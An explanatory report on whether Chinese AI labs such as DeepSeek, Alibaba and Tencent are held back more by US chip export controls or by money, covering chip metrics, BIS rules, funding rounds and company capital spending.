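# What limits Chinese AI labs: money, chips and US export controls

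## AI chips, export rules and what a binding constraint is

China has several of the world's strongest AI developers, including the start-up DeepSeek and the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent. They have less computing power than the leading American labs. The usual explanation is that the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But Chinese labs also have much less money than their American rivals, and making more chips available would not help a lab that cannot afford to buy them.

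The effects of subsidies and export controls depend on whether Chinese labs are limited more by chips or by money. If chips are the tighter limit, labs will be unable to turn most of any new state funding into computing power, while a change in the US rules will soon affect what they can train and sell. If money is the tighter limit, subsidies will help a lot and tighter rules will have little effect.

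### What an accelerator does

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it consists mostly of multiplying those numbers by others and adding up the results. An accelerator does thousands of these operations at a time, compared with a handful on an ordinary processor. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research institute Epoch AI, chips are the most important physical input to AI, and a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and its chips made up 67% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative.

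US policy concentrates on computing power, which people in the field call "compute". According to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, this is because China has plenty of data, factories and skilled people, while compute is one of the few inputs that are both scarce and controllable.

Labs use compute to train models and to run them for users, which is called inference. In training, chips process an enormous body of text and adjust the model's parameters after each batch. This takes too much arithmetic for a single chip to finish in a reasonable time, so thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results. Training therefore needs fast links between chips as well as fast arithmetic, because a chip sits idle while it waits for results from other chips.

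Inference has two stages with different bottlenecks. The chip first reads the user's prompt, processing all the words together, so its speed at arithmetic is the limit. Then it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token it has to fetch all the model's parameters from memory again. The technical blogger calwoo, in *Memory-Bound Inference*, calculates the effect for LLaMA-2-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 14 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, reads 3,350 gigabytes a second from its memory, so each token takes at least 4.2 milliseconds, or at most about 238 tokens a second. In that time the chip does about 14 billion operations, well under 1% of what it could do. Companies reduce this waste by serving many users together, so that each read of the parameters produces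 a token for every user.

The size of the memory matters as well as its speed. *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing*, by the blogger sgopaluni, gives the example of Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times larger, whose parameters fill 140 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model has to be split across two chips, and part of the time each answer takes is then spent moving data between them.

### H100-equivalents

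Chip counts are a poor measure of compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. CSIS adds that the gap in computing power is wider because the American chips are better.

The usual remedy is to convert every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the method:

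H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, does about 0.15 times as many as an H100, so a thousand of them count as 150 H100e. Epoch AI bases the comparison on operations with 8-bit numbers because inference now commonly runs on them and the major labs also train with them. It calls the result an imperfect proxy because it relies on the chips' specifications on paper.

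The largest omission from the H100e unit is memory. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100e. But its memory is larger and faster, holding 141 gigabytes and transferring 4,800 gigabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. At that speed, a token in the LLaMA example takes 2.9 milliseconds instead of 4.2, a speed gain of over 40% that the unit doesn't capture. The H20 counts for less than a sixth of an H100, yet *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, says it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users.

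The choice of number format can also change the totals a lot. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise. The think tank IFP estimated that the United States would get 21 or 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026 if China could neither import nor smuggle any, depending on the format used for Blackwell. The unit also leaves out software, and ChinaTalk regards it as an open question how close Huawei's chips come to their specifications in practice.

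Epoch AI has therefore begun to publish a second measure, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on operations per second (Li, 2026, *Inference Performance Index*). By this measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold (Li, 2026, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*). An H100e total is a fair guide to how much training a stock of chips could support, but a much worse guide to how many users those chips could serve. This matters for China because its legal chip imports in 2024 and early 2025 were mostly H20s.

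### The US rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it list sensitive goods and forbid anyone to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country without a licence. The seller applies for the licence, and BIS and other agencies decide under a policy they announce beforehand. Applicants should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while under "case-by-case review" the agencies weigh each application on its merits. An easier policy encourages more sellers to apply. When BIS eased its policy for some chips in 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

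Five dates matter for what follows.

- On 7 October 2022 BIS released the first rule, which restricted chips that combined high arithmetic performance with fast links and so stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 to China.
- In October 2023 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to take in the chips Nvidia had designed to fit under the first rule.
- In April 2025 sales of the H20, Nvidia's next design for China, came to a stop.
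- On 15 January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as the Federal Register (2026) records.
- On 19 November 2026 a rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

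Nvidia responded to each of the first two rules with new designs. After the 2022 rule, it slowed the links between chips but barely changed their arithmetic speed, producing the A800 and H800. The 2023 rule was far stricter on arithmetic speed, so Nvidia cut the H20's to about 15% of the H200's and kept its memory fast. As a result, the chips Chinese labs could legally buy in 2021, 2023 and 2024 had different strengths. The 2026 policy limits both arithmetic and memory speed. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have memory that delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second and score below 21,000 in "total processing performance", a BIS measure that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number.

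The 2023 rule also required a licence for controlled chips going to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were delivered, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. A Chinese company could no longer buy the chips for a subsidiary in Singapore without a licence. It could still rent them there from somebody else, because BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing time over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that option.

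### When an input is a binding constraint

A lab needs chips, money, electricity, engineers and data all at once. An input is a binding constraint if a little more of it would let the lab do more, while more of the other inputs would not. In a bakery with plenty of flour but only one small oven, the oven is the binding constraint, because more flour would not let the bakery make more bread.

For chips and money the simplest model is one line:

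chips obtained = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and (quantity on sale)

In this illustrative example, a lab has $1 billion to spend and 10,000 chips are on sale at $40,000 each. The lab could afford 25,000 chips but can buy only 10,000, which leaves $600 million unspent. Chips are the binding constraint, because the lab would buy more if more were on sale, while another $100 million from investors would change nothing. If the lab had $200 million, it could buy only 5,000 chips. Money would then be the binding constraint, and a US rule that cut the supply from 10,000 to 6,000 would not affect the lab. The binding constraint switches from money to chips at a budget of $400 million, the price of all 10,000 chips.

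In practice, a lab that reaches such a limit can usually buy more chips at a higher price. China has a grey market in which traders resell export-controlled chips, which is not illegal there. Suppose the lab can buy as many as it likes on that market for $80,000 each, double the official price. It first buys the 10,000 chips available at the official price, then spends its remaining $600 million on 7,500 more. It ends up with 17,500 chips, compared with 10,000 if there were no grey market and 25,000 if it could buy them all at the official price. The scarcity now raises the price of extra chips, but the lab can still get more by spending more.

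How much it buys depends on the grey-market price:

| Grey-market price | Chips the lab gets | Extra chips from another $1 million | Gain from one more chip at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grey market | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| $200,000 | 13,000 | 5 | 0.8 |
| $80,000 | 17,500 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| $50,000 | 22,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| $40,000 (no mark-up) | 25,000 | 25 | 0 |

The last column needs explaining. When one more chip goes on sale at the official price of $40,000, the lab buys it and has $40,000 less to spend on the grey market, where a chip costs $80,000. The lab gains one chip but forgoes half a chip, so its net gain is half a chip.

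Between the top and bottom rows, more money and more official supply would both help, so there is no single constraint under the strict definition. The mark-up determines how much each is worth. At double the price, a lab that insists on 25,000 chips pays $1.6 billion instead of $1 billion, so the export rules affect it much like a $600 million tax. A rich company may pay that, but a start-up probably cannot, and its managers could truthfully say they are short of both chips and money.

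In the model, policies act on quantity, price or budget. US rules change either the quantity of chips on sale or the risk smugglers take, and therefore the price they charge. A state investment in a lab raises its budget. A compute voucher, with which a Chinese local government pays part of a company's bill for rented computing, lowers the price the company faces.

More money can get one lab more chips without increasing China's total supply. If the number of chips reaching China is fixed, a lab with new funding can outbid the others, but they then get fewer. Money that goes to every lab at once would only raise the grey-market price, unless the higher price brought in more supply through smuggling, renting abroad or domestic production. Policy can still make a difference when the total is fixed. CSIS argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough compute for at least one lab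 to match the Americans, and money is one way to gather it.

### Three tests

Nobody outside a lab can see its budget and its options in this detail. Three things that outsiders can see give some indication.

One test of what limits a lab is whether extra money turns into chips. If a company raises a large sum and its computing capacity grows in step, money was holding it back. If the cash sits in the bank, or managers tell investors they are spending less than planned because they cannot get hardware, the limit was the supply of chips. Data centres take many months to build, so cash left unspent a few weeks after a funding round is not evidence of a chip shortage.

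Another test is whether buyers pay more than the list price. If a lab pays double for a chip, the chip is worth at least that much to it, and it could not get enough at the ordinary price. But most AI chips have no single list price, and Epoch AI has to estimate what buyers paid from reported deals. The practical comparison is therefore with what customers in other countries pay for the same chip at the same time. Chips can also be scarce when prices are low, because a seller may keep to its official price and ration its stock, leaving buyers on a waiting list.

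The strongest evidence comes from what happens to labs when a rule changes the supply of chips. Each event in the list above changed, or could have changed, the number of chips on sale to Chinese companies without directly changing how much money they had. If a lab delays a model or limits its users soon after supply falls, and nothing else has changed, chips were the binding constraint. If it carries on as before, chips may not have been binding, or the lab may have stockpiled them before the rule arrived, a common precaution that can hide the effect for a year. The effect of easing US rules is harder to interpret because the number of chips on sale also depends on Beijing. IFP expects the Chinese government to protect demand for domestic chips with procurement mandates and limits on foreign ones. The newest rule is barely two weeks old, and data centres that already served Chinese companies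 have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the first real evidence of its effect will come in February 2027 at the earliest.

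## DeepSeek: 50 billion yuan raised and too few chips

DeepSeek is a good first case because it got chips and money at different times. Liang Wenfeng founded the lab in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fund had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the October 2022 export rule stopped their sale to China. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview Liang gave in July 2024, nobody in China outside the big technology companies had a comparable stock. An A100 does just under a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so 10,000 of them equal about 3,000 H100e.

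Liang said in the interview that DeepSeek had no plans to look for investors. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, blaming the bans on shipments of advanced chips instead. He didn't think Chinese industry in general was short of money either. In his view, companies as profitable as ByteDance and Tencent had the capital to innovate but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people. His claim about money is believable for a small lab with a rich owner in 2024, but it is weak evidence of what a lab needs in 2026, when the largest models cost far more to train.

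The number of chips DeepSeek had by then is uncertain. ChinaTalk quotes a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that it had more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Hopper chips include the H100 and the much weaker H20, so 50,000 of them could be equivalent to anywhere from 7,500 to 50,000 H100s.

### The first outside money

By the spring of 2026 Liang had changed his mind about investors. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, and valued the company at about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money, according to the China newsletter Sinocism (2026). The amounts below come from TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), except Monolith's, which is from *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (智东西). The shares are calculated from a total of exactly 50 billion yuan.

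| Investor | Billion yuan | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | 40% |
| Tencent | 10 | 20% |
| CATL (batteries) | 5 | 10% |
| JD.com | 3 | 6% |
| NetEase | 3 | 6% |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 6% |
| Monolith | 3 | 6% |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (state) | 1 | 2% |
| Others | about 2 | about 4% |

Liang was therefore the largest investor in his own company's funding round. The state contributed little of the money, but its fund got better terms than anyone else. 智东西 reports that all the other investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang controls, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner. TMTPOST reported that most of the money was for computing infrastructure, hiring and model development.

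### The investor meeting of 20 May

While the round was closing, Liang spent nearly four hours online answering the new investors' questions. A transcript leaked in July. If genuine, it is the fullest account any Chinese lab has given of its chips and budget.

DeepSeek has not authenticated the leaked transcript. Bloomberg had not verified it either, and the company did not immediately respond to its questions (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). The meeting almost certainly happened, since ChainCatcher, a Chinese news site, had described it, including the two seats allotted to each institution, before the transcript leaked. Fan and Li also report that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because the posts about Liang's remarks had frustrated him, which would be an odd reaction to a forgery. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked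 investor call*, adds that Liang's remarks on pricing match a profit margin of 545% that DeepSeek published in 2025, but this is weaker evidence because a forger could have looked up the figure.

A transcript of a genuine recording can still contain errors. Beliūnas warns that speech recognition garbled the names of some competing models. Wu (2026) suspects, in the annotated English version *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, that one remark about open source came out as its opposite. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million, and some English versions give amounts that are wrong by a factor of ten. Sinocism prints both languages side by side, so readers can check that the round was 50 billion yuan, not 5 billion.

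Liang apparently said that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's "H-series" chips, and that most of it had arrived in the previous two months, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* gives the figure in H100s instead. Some of the H-series chips could be H20s, which are weaker than H100s, so 20,000 H100e is best read as an upper figure. Either way, DeepSeek had probably owned fewer than 10,000 H100e at the start of the year, which suggests that Patel's 50,000 chips were mostly weak ones or never existed.

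According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 accelerators, fewer than it gave the bigger internet companies. Liang told investors that those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that he bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

Liang also said the American labs had about 20 times as much compute as DeepSeek. He said the largest models have roughly 800 billion active parameters (those used for each token), while the best Chinese ones have tens of billions. According to Digital Citizen, Liang estimated that a model on the American scale would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. By Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so 50,000 of them would be about 125,000 H100e,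 six times everything DeepSeek owned. The 16,000 chips from Huawei would be 8% of the Ascends needed.

### Whether compute explains everything

Liang told the investors that every difference between Chinese and American AI, including in talent and applications, comes from the difference in compute. He argued that researchers learn by running experiments, so researchers at a lab with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn more slowly. According to Wu, Liang said that he trains the largest model DeepSeek's resources allow, without believing that it is large enough. If so, compute limited the size of DeepSeek's models.

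But a shortage of compute can be a shortage of money. Liang gave two causes for the gap himself: Chinese labs cannot buy the chips, and they invest less capital than the Americans. He also had a reason to stress compute in front of people who were about to give him 30 billion yuan, since compute is something their money could buy. (He had no such audience in 2024, when he blamed the export bans alone.)

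Some of his answers do not fit the claim. In part of the question-and-answer session published by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, an investor asked about post-training, the later stage in which a lab refines a model with selected examples and feedback. Liang replied that the main gap was in high-quality labelled data and that the bottleneck was time. He said DeepSeek was already expanding the work as fast as it could, and that neither money nor chips limited the pace. Two questions earlier, he had said that DeepSeek could not afford to label as much data as American labs, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. The two answers conflict on whether money matters, but if either is right, more chips would not have helped much.

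He said something similar about continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from its work, which he considers the main unsolved problem on the way to human-level AI. Nobody has found a method that works, and looking for one takes ideas and very few chips. He also complained that too many Chinese companies build foundation models, which divides the country's resources among them, while the United States concentrates its resources in about three labs. If he is right, China could give one lab far more compute by combining chips it already has.

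Compute seems to explain the size of DeepSeek's models and much of the pace of its research, and data and organisation part of the rest. Prices help to show how much of the compute gap is due to money.

### The price of 50,000 chips

According to Zhang, Liang said that DeepSeek could not train a model on the American scale even if it spent the whole round on compute. We can check this using the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. 智东西, citing the American technology outlet The Information, reports that one cost about 15 million yuan in China in the summer of 2026 and 19 million by October, more than five times the price in most countries. These are grey-market prices, because Nvidia is not allowed to sell the B300 to China. The B300 server is a reasonable stand-in for the GB300, which uses the same generation of accelerator in a different system.

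Fifty thousand chips fill 6,250 such servers:

| Price of a server (yuan) | Cost of 50,000 chips (yuan) | Chips that 50 billion yuan buys |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million (most countries, at most) | 24 billion | 105,000 |
| 8 million | 50 billion | 50,000 |
| 15 million (China, summer 2026) | 94 billion | 27,000 |
| 19 million (China, October 2026) | 119 billion | 21,000 |

So Liang was right, provided a server already cost more than 8 million yuan in May. At Chinese prices the first round would have bought about half the chips he needed or fewer, before paying for buildings, electricity and the network between servers. At foreign prices it would have bought twice as many as he needed. Money would have run out first, but only because of the mark-up, and the mark-up exists mostly because of the export controls. On 50,000 chips it comes to at least 95 billion yuan at October's prices, nearly twice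 the entire first round. (Some caution is in order. Without the controls, DeepSeek would still have had to queue for chips with everybody else, and memory is scarce worldwide.)

After the pause in July, DeepSeek's second round raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) by the end of October. The Information first reported the round in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and Chinese company records support the total. Tencent accounted for about 9.6% of the round in those records, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. It reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, which implies a total of about 104 billion. State investors supplied 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first.

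Fan and Li reported that in July DeepSeek was looking for at least 10 billion yuan in this round. According to Yicai, the target was later 50 billion, and the company raised it to about 100 billion because demand was so strong. DeepSeek's own reasons for the increase, according to 智东西, were that Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive and that it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended. Since DeepSeek could double the round when chips became more expensive, it is not very short of money. The two rounds together come to about 155 billion yuan, enough to buy 50,000 chips at October's price with about 37 billion left over.

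It is less clear whether DeepSeek can find the chips. In May, according to Wu, Liang said that chips were hard to buy and that he would not pay an extremely high price. He said DeepSeek's purchasing department would have done a brilliant job if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in a year. *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, an article in TMTPOST's Chinese edition (钛媒体), puts the company's spending on AI infrastructure at 11 billion yuan from January to July 2026, a rate of about 19 billion a year. At 20 billion a year, the 50,000 chips would take six years to buy, by which time they would be obsolete.

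Since the second round, chip supply has limited DeepSeek more than money has. Paying more could get it more chips, since Liang spoke of what he could buy "at a reasonable price", and the company has since raised money partly to pay more. But the price of a server rose by more than a quarter in the four months of the round, and an order for 6,250 of them would presumably push it up further. Huawei's supply is harder to increase. Liang told investors that Huawei's large systems match Nvidia's on price and performance and that its only real problem is production capacity, so extra money would not get him the missing 184,000 chips any time soon.

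The timing of DeepSeek's deliveries also suggests that its own funds were enough once chips were on offer. Most of its 20,000 H100e arrived between March and May, before the investors' money did, although it may have ordered them knowing that the money was coming. Revenue could not have covered the purchase. 钛媒体 puts revenue for January to July at about 475 million yuan, less than a twentieth of the infrastructure spending, and the net loss at more than 700 million. The same article says that annualised revenue doubled to $1 billion in about three months, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless sales rose sharply after July.

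### What efficient methods save

Many people concluded from DeepSeek's earlier models that a clever lab doesn't need many chips. DeepSeek does save on chips, and two of its methods account for much of the savings.

The first is multi-head latent attention, or MLA. As a model generates text, it stores data about every earlier token and rereads it for each new one. With many users and long conversations, this data takes up much of a chip's memory and adds to the fetching that slows generation. MLA compresses this data. According to ChinaTalk's translation of the 2024 interview, this cuts memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the common method needs, so one chip can serve many more users. The other method, a sparse "mixture of experts", divides the model into many parts and uses only a few for each token. The model can then store a lot of knowledge while doing the arithmetic of a much smaller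 one.

DeepSeek V2, the 2024 model that introduced MLA, cost users 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Larger Chinese companies cut their prices within days. At the 545% margin published in 2025, computing power would cost DeepSeek less than a sixth of its revenue, although Beliūnas calls the margin theoretical.

These methods help much less with catching up in training. The arithmetic needed to train a model is roughly

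operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with ten times the active parameters needs ten times the arithmetic on the same text, and a hundred times if the amount of text also grows tenfold. MLA mainly saves memory during inference, so it barely reduces the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the number of active parameters, but Liang's comparison of 800 billion for the American models with tens of billions counts only active parameters, so it already reflects that saving.

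Rivals can also copy DeepSeek's efficiency gains, because it publishes its methods. Liang said in 2024 that there are no secrets in technology, and that copying it only takes time and money. A rival with 20 times the chips can adopt the same method and get 20 times as much out of it. Liang also estimated in 2024 that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign labs for the same result, with a factor of two due to model design and training and another factor of two due to data. By 2026 he was telling investors that Chinese labs were more efficient than foreign ones. That would be a large change in two years, and his only evidence for it seems to be that DeepSeek gets comparable results from less hardware.

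People also use AI more when it gets cheaper. The participants in Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* agreed that DeepSeek's methods cut hardware costs, but they expected little change in long-run demand for computing power. They said that most companies were struggling to get enough. DeepSeek itself, though best known for saving chips, told its investors that it would buy as many as it could afford.

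### How far behind DeepSeek is

Reports of the meeting disagree about how far behind Liang thinks DeepSeek is. Zhang reports 12 to 18 months. In Wu's version, Liang says 12 months, 12 to 18 months and 6 to 12 months in quick succession, then sums up the lag as "two years". Liang wants to cut it to between three and six months.

Independent estimates based on test results are shorter. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That figure is almost a year old, and it is based on the best model from any Chinese lab, so DeepSeek's own lag would be at least as long and often longer. It also covers only released models and the skills that benchmarks test. Liang may have been thinking of size, where his own figures suggest a wider gap.

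A rough calculation shows how a lag in months relates to a gap in compute. Suppose a lab triples its chips every year and also learns to get three times as much out of each, so its effective compute grows ninefold a year. A lab with a twentieth of the leader's compute would then need about 16 months to grow twentyfold and match the leader's current level, which is within Liang's 12 to 18 months. A lag of seven months would correspond to a gap of less than fourfold, so if Epoch AI's figure is right, either the gap that matters is much smaller than twentyfold or Chinese labs save a lot of compute by learning from American models. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek would need between a third and three fifths of an American lab's compute to cut its lag to three to six months.

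## Alibaba, Tencent and the start-ups: what their accounts show

DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so outsiders have to infer its finances from leaks and company records. Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies, so they report every quarter how much they invested and how much cash they have left, and their managers sometimes explain why they spent less than planned. Two start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax, published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

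### What the two giants spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers and data centres. Alibaba and Tencent do not report their spending on AI chips separately, but both attribute most of the recent growth in their capex to AI. The table gives their capex in billions of yuan.

| Quarter | Alibaba | Tencent | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 38.7 | 19.1 | 57.8 |
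| July–September 2025 | 31.5 | 13.0 | 44.5 |
| April–June 2026 | 67.7 | 52.8 | 120.5 |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | 81.4 | 131.9 |

Alibaba's figures come from the results it published in August (Alibaba, 2026) and from Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Tencent's come from Tencent (2025) and 韦's *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* (2026). The exception is Tencent's figure for July to September 2025, which is calculated from the 527% increase reported in Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

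Alibaba's drop in spending from 67.7 to 50.5 billion yuan probably means little. Most of the money goes on computing hardware, which arrives in batches, as 王 (2026) points out in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*. Spending did grow over the year, but partly because prices rose. In both 2026 quarters, Alibaba's reasons for spending more included higher prices for chip components and additional general-purpose processors (CPUs) for AI agents. Its 60% increase in spending in July to September therefore bought less than 60% more AI computing power.

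Tencent's capex leaves out a large part of what it pays for compute. In July to September its free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after investment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan. According to 韦, it would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for compute. Those payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, on top of the 65.1 billion that Tencent paid in cash for capital expenditure. In total, Tencent paid about 151 billion yuan ($23 billion) in three months, nearly twice the headline capex figure. The same calculation with figures from Tencent (2026) gives another 51 billion yuan of advance payments for April to June. Tencent books these payments under operations, so they are probably for rented capacity rather than servers it will own.

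### Tencent's unspent money in 2025

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in March 2026 that export restrictions had held back the company's spending in 2025. Capital expenditure that year was about 79 billion yuan, only slightly more than the 77 billion spent in 2024 and below internal expectations, because Tencent could not get enough advanced chips, according to Reuters' *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* (2026).

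Tencent's cash position supports that explanation, though managers might also prefer it to admitting that they were cautious. The company's net cash (cash minus debt) rose from 102.4 to 107.1 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2025, according to gmt8press' *Tencent Holdings* (2026), even though it spent 19.6 billion yuan buying back its own shares. That is nearly as much as its capex of 22.4 billion. Tencent wouldn't have spent so much on buybacks if it had needed the money for chips.

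The shortfall was modest, however. Tencent had told investors in early 2025 to expect capex in the low teens as a percentage of revenue, or roughly 90 to 100 billion yuan. If it had met that plan, it would still have spent less than a fifth of what Microsoft did. (The plan may itself have been low because managers already knew that chips were scarce, so the shortfall is a minimum for the effect of the controls.)

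A year later Tencent was spending more than six times as much per quarter, while its revenue had grown 8% and its profit 0.3%, too little to explain the increase. Either more computing power was available or Tencent wanted it more, and there is some evidence for both. Lau spoke in November of leasing and building capacity outside China, a source of chips that the earlier rules had left open. Demand had also risen sharply. WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI office assistant, brought in more than five times as much revenue in July to September as in the previous quarter, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026). This fits Liang Wenfeng's remark in 2024 that companies like Tencent had the capital but lacked confidence.

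The spending has used up Tencent's spare cash. By the end of September it had net debt of 13.7 billion yuan, a swing of about 121 billion in nine months. Tencent is not yet short of money, since it earns 65 billion yuan a quarter and in June held shares in other listed companies worth 487 billion. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, expects cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027. He also expects the advance payments to fall, because Tencent has signed long-term contracts. By the autumn Tencent had enough compute to assign more to outside customers, including those who rent its chips, according to its results announcement for July to September.

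### Alibaba's cash and its plans

Alibaba also had money to spare in 2025, so something other than a lack of cash kept it from buying more chips. From July to September it spent 35 billion yuan on a price war in food delivery, according to 王, more than its entire capex for the quarter.

Since then the company has cut its delivery losses and raised its AI spending. Its net cash outflow was 44.7 billion yuan in April to June 2026 and 34.5 billion in July to September. It held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of June, enough for about three years at that rate. In August it raised another HK$80 billion by selling new shares, all of it for AI, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Its finance chief told investors that he wants free cash flow to turn positive as early as possible, Yicai reported. So Alibaba's managers also have to justify what they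 spend.

But Alibaba's managers cite supply as the constraint. On the November earnings call, chief executive Eddie Wu said that changes in countries' rules on computing power might force Alibaba to lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. (Data centres are measured by the electricity they can draw, and 20 gigawatts is roughly the output of 20 nuclear reactors.) TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that capex might fall somewhat as a result. Wu has also said that money invested in AI computing should pay for itself within three years. If he believes that, Alibaba, with hundreds of billions of yuan in the bank, ought to buy every chip it can get, though he may be less sure of the returns than he tells investors.

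Alibaba can afford large losses on AI because its other businesses pay for them. From July to September, the division that develops its Qwen models and the Qwen app lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. Its e-commerce group made 38.9 billion in the same three months.

### The gap with American spending

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). That averages $163 billion a quarter, about eight times the $19.7 billion that Alibaba and Tencent together spent in July to September.

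The comparison is rough. The American figure is what companies planned early in the year to spend. The Chinese figure leaves out Tencent's advance payments and all spending by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which is one of China's largest chip buyers but is not publicly listed. Counting the advance payments, and using what Tencent actually paid in cash, brings the Chinese total to about $30 billion and the ratio to between five and six. American companies also have large rental contracts outside their capex, so the true ratio is probably closer to eight.

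Most of this gap comes from the size of the companies. The four American firms had revenue of roughly $1.6 trillion in 2025, while Alibaba and Tencent take in about $290 billion a year at their latest rate, a difference that lifting the export controls would not close. The American firms plan to invest about 40% of the previous year's revenue. In July to September, Tencent's capex was a similar share of its revenue, at 39%, while Alibaba's was 19%. If Alibaba had also invested 40%, the two would have spent about $28 billion that quarter, and the American firms would still have spent almost six times as much.

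### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

The start-ups have no shopping or games business to fund them. Zhipu, founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, sells models mostly to Chinese companies and public bodies. MiniMax, from Shanghai, earns most of its money from consumer apps outside China. The figures below are from the two companies' listing prospectuses.

| | Zhipu, January–June 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 |
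|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan | $53 million |
| Research and development | 1.59 billion yuan | $180 million |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan | $512 million |
| Cash at the end of the period | 2.55 billion yuan | about $1 billion |

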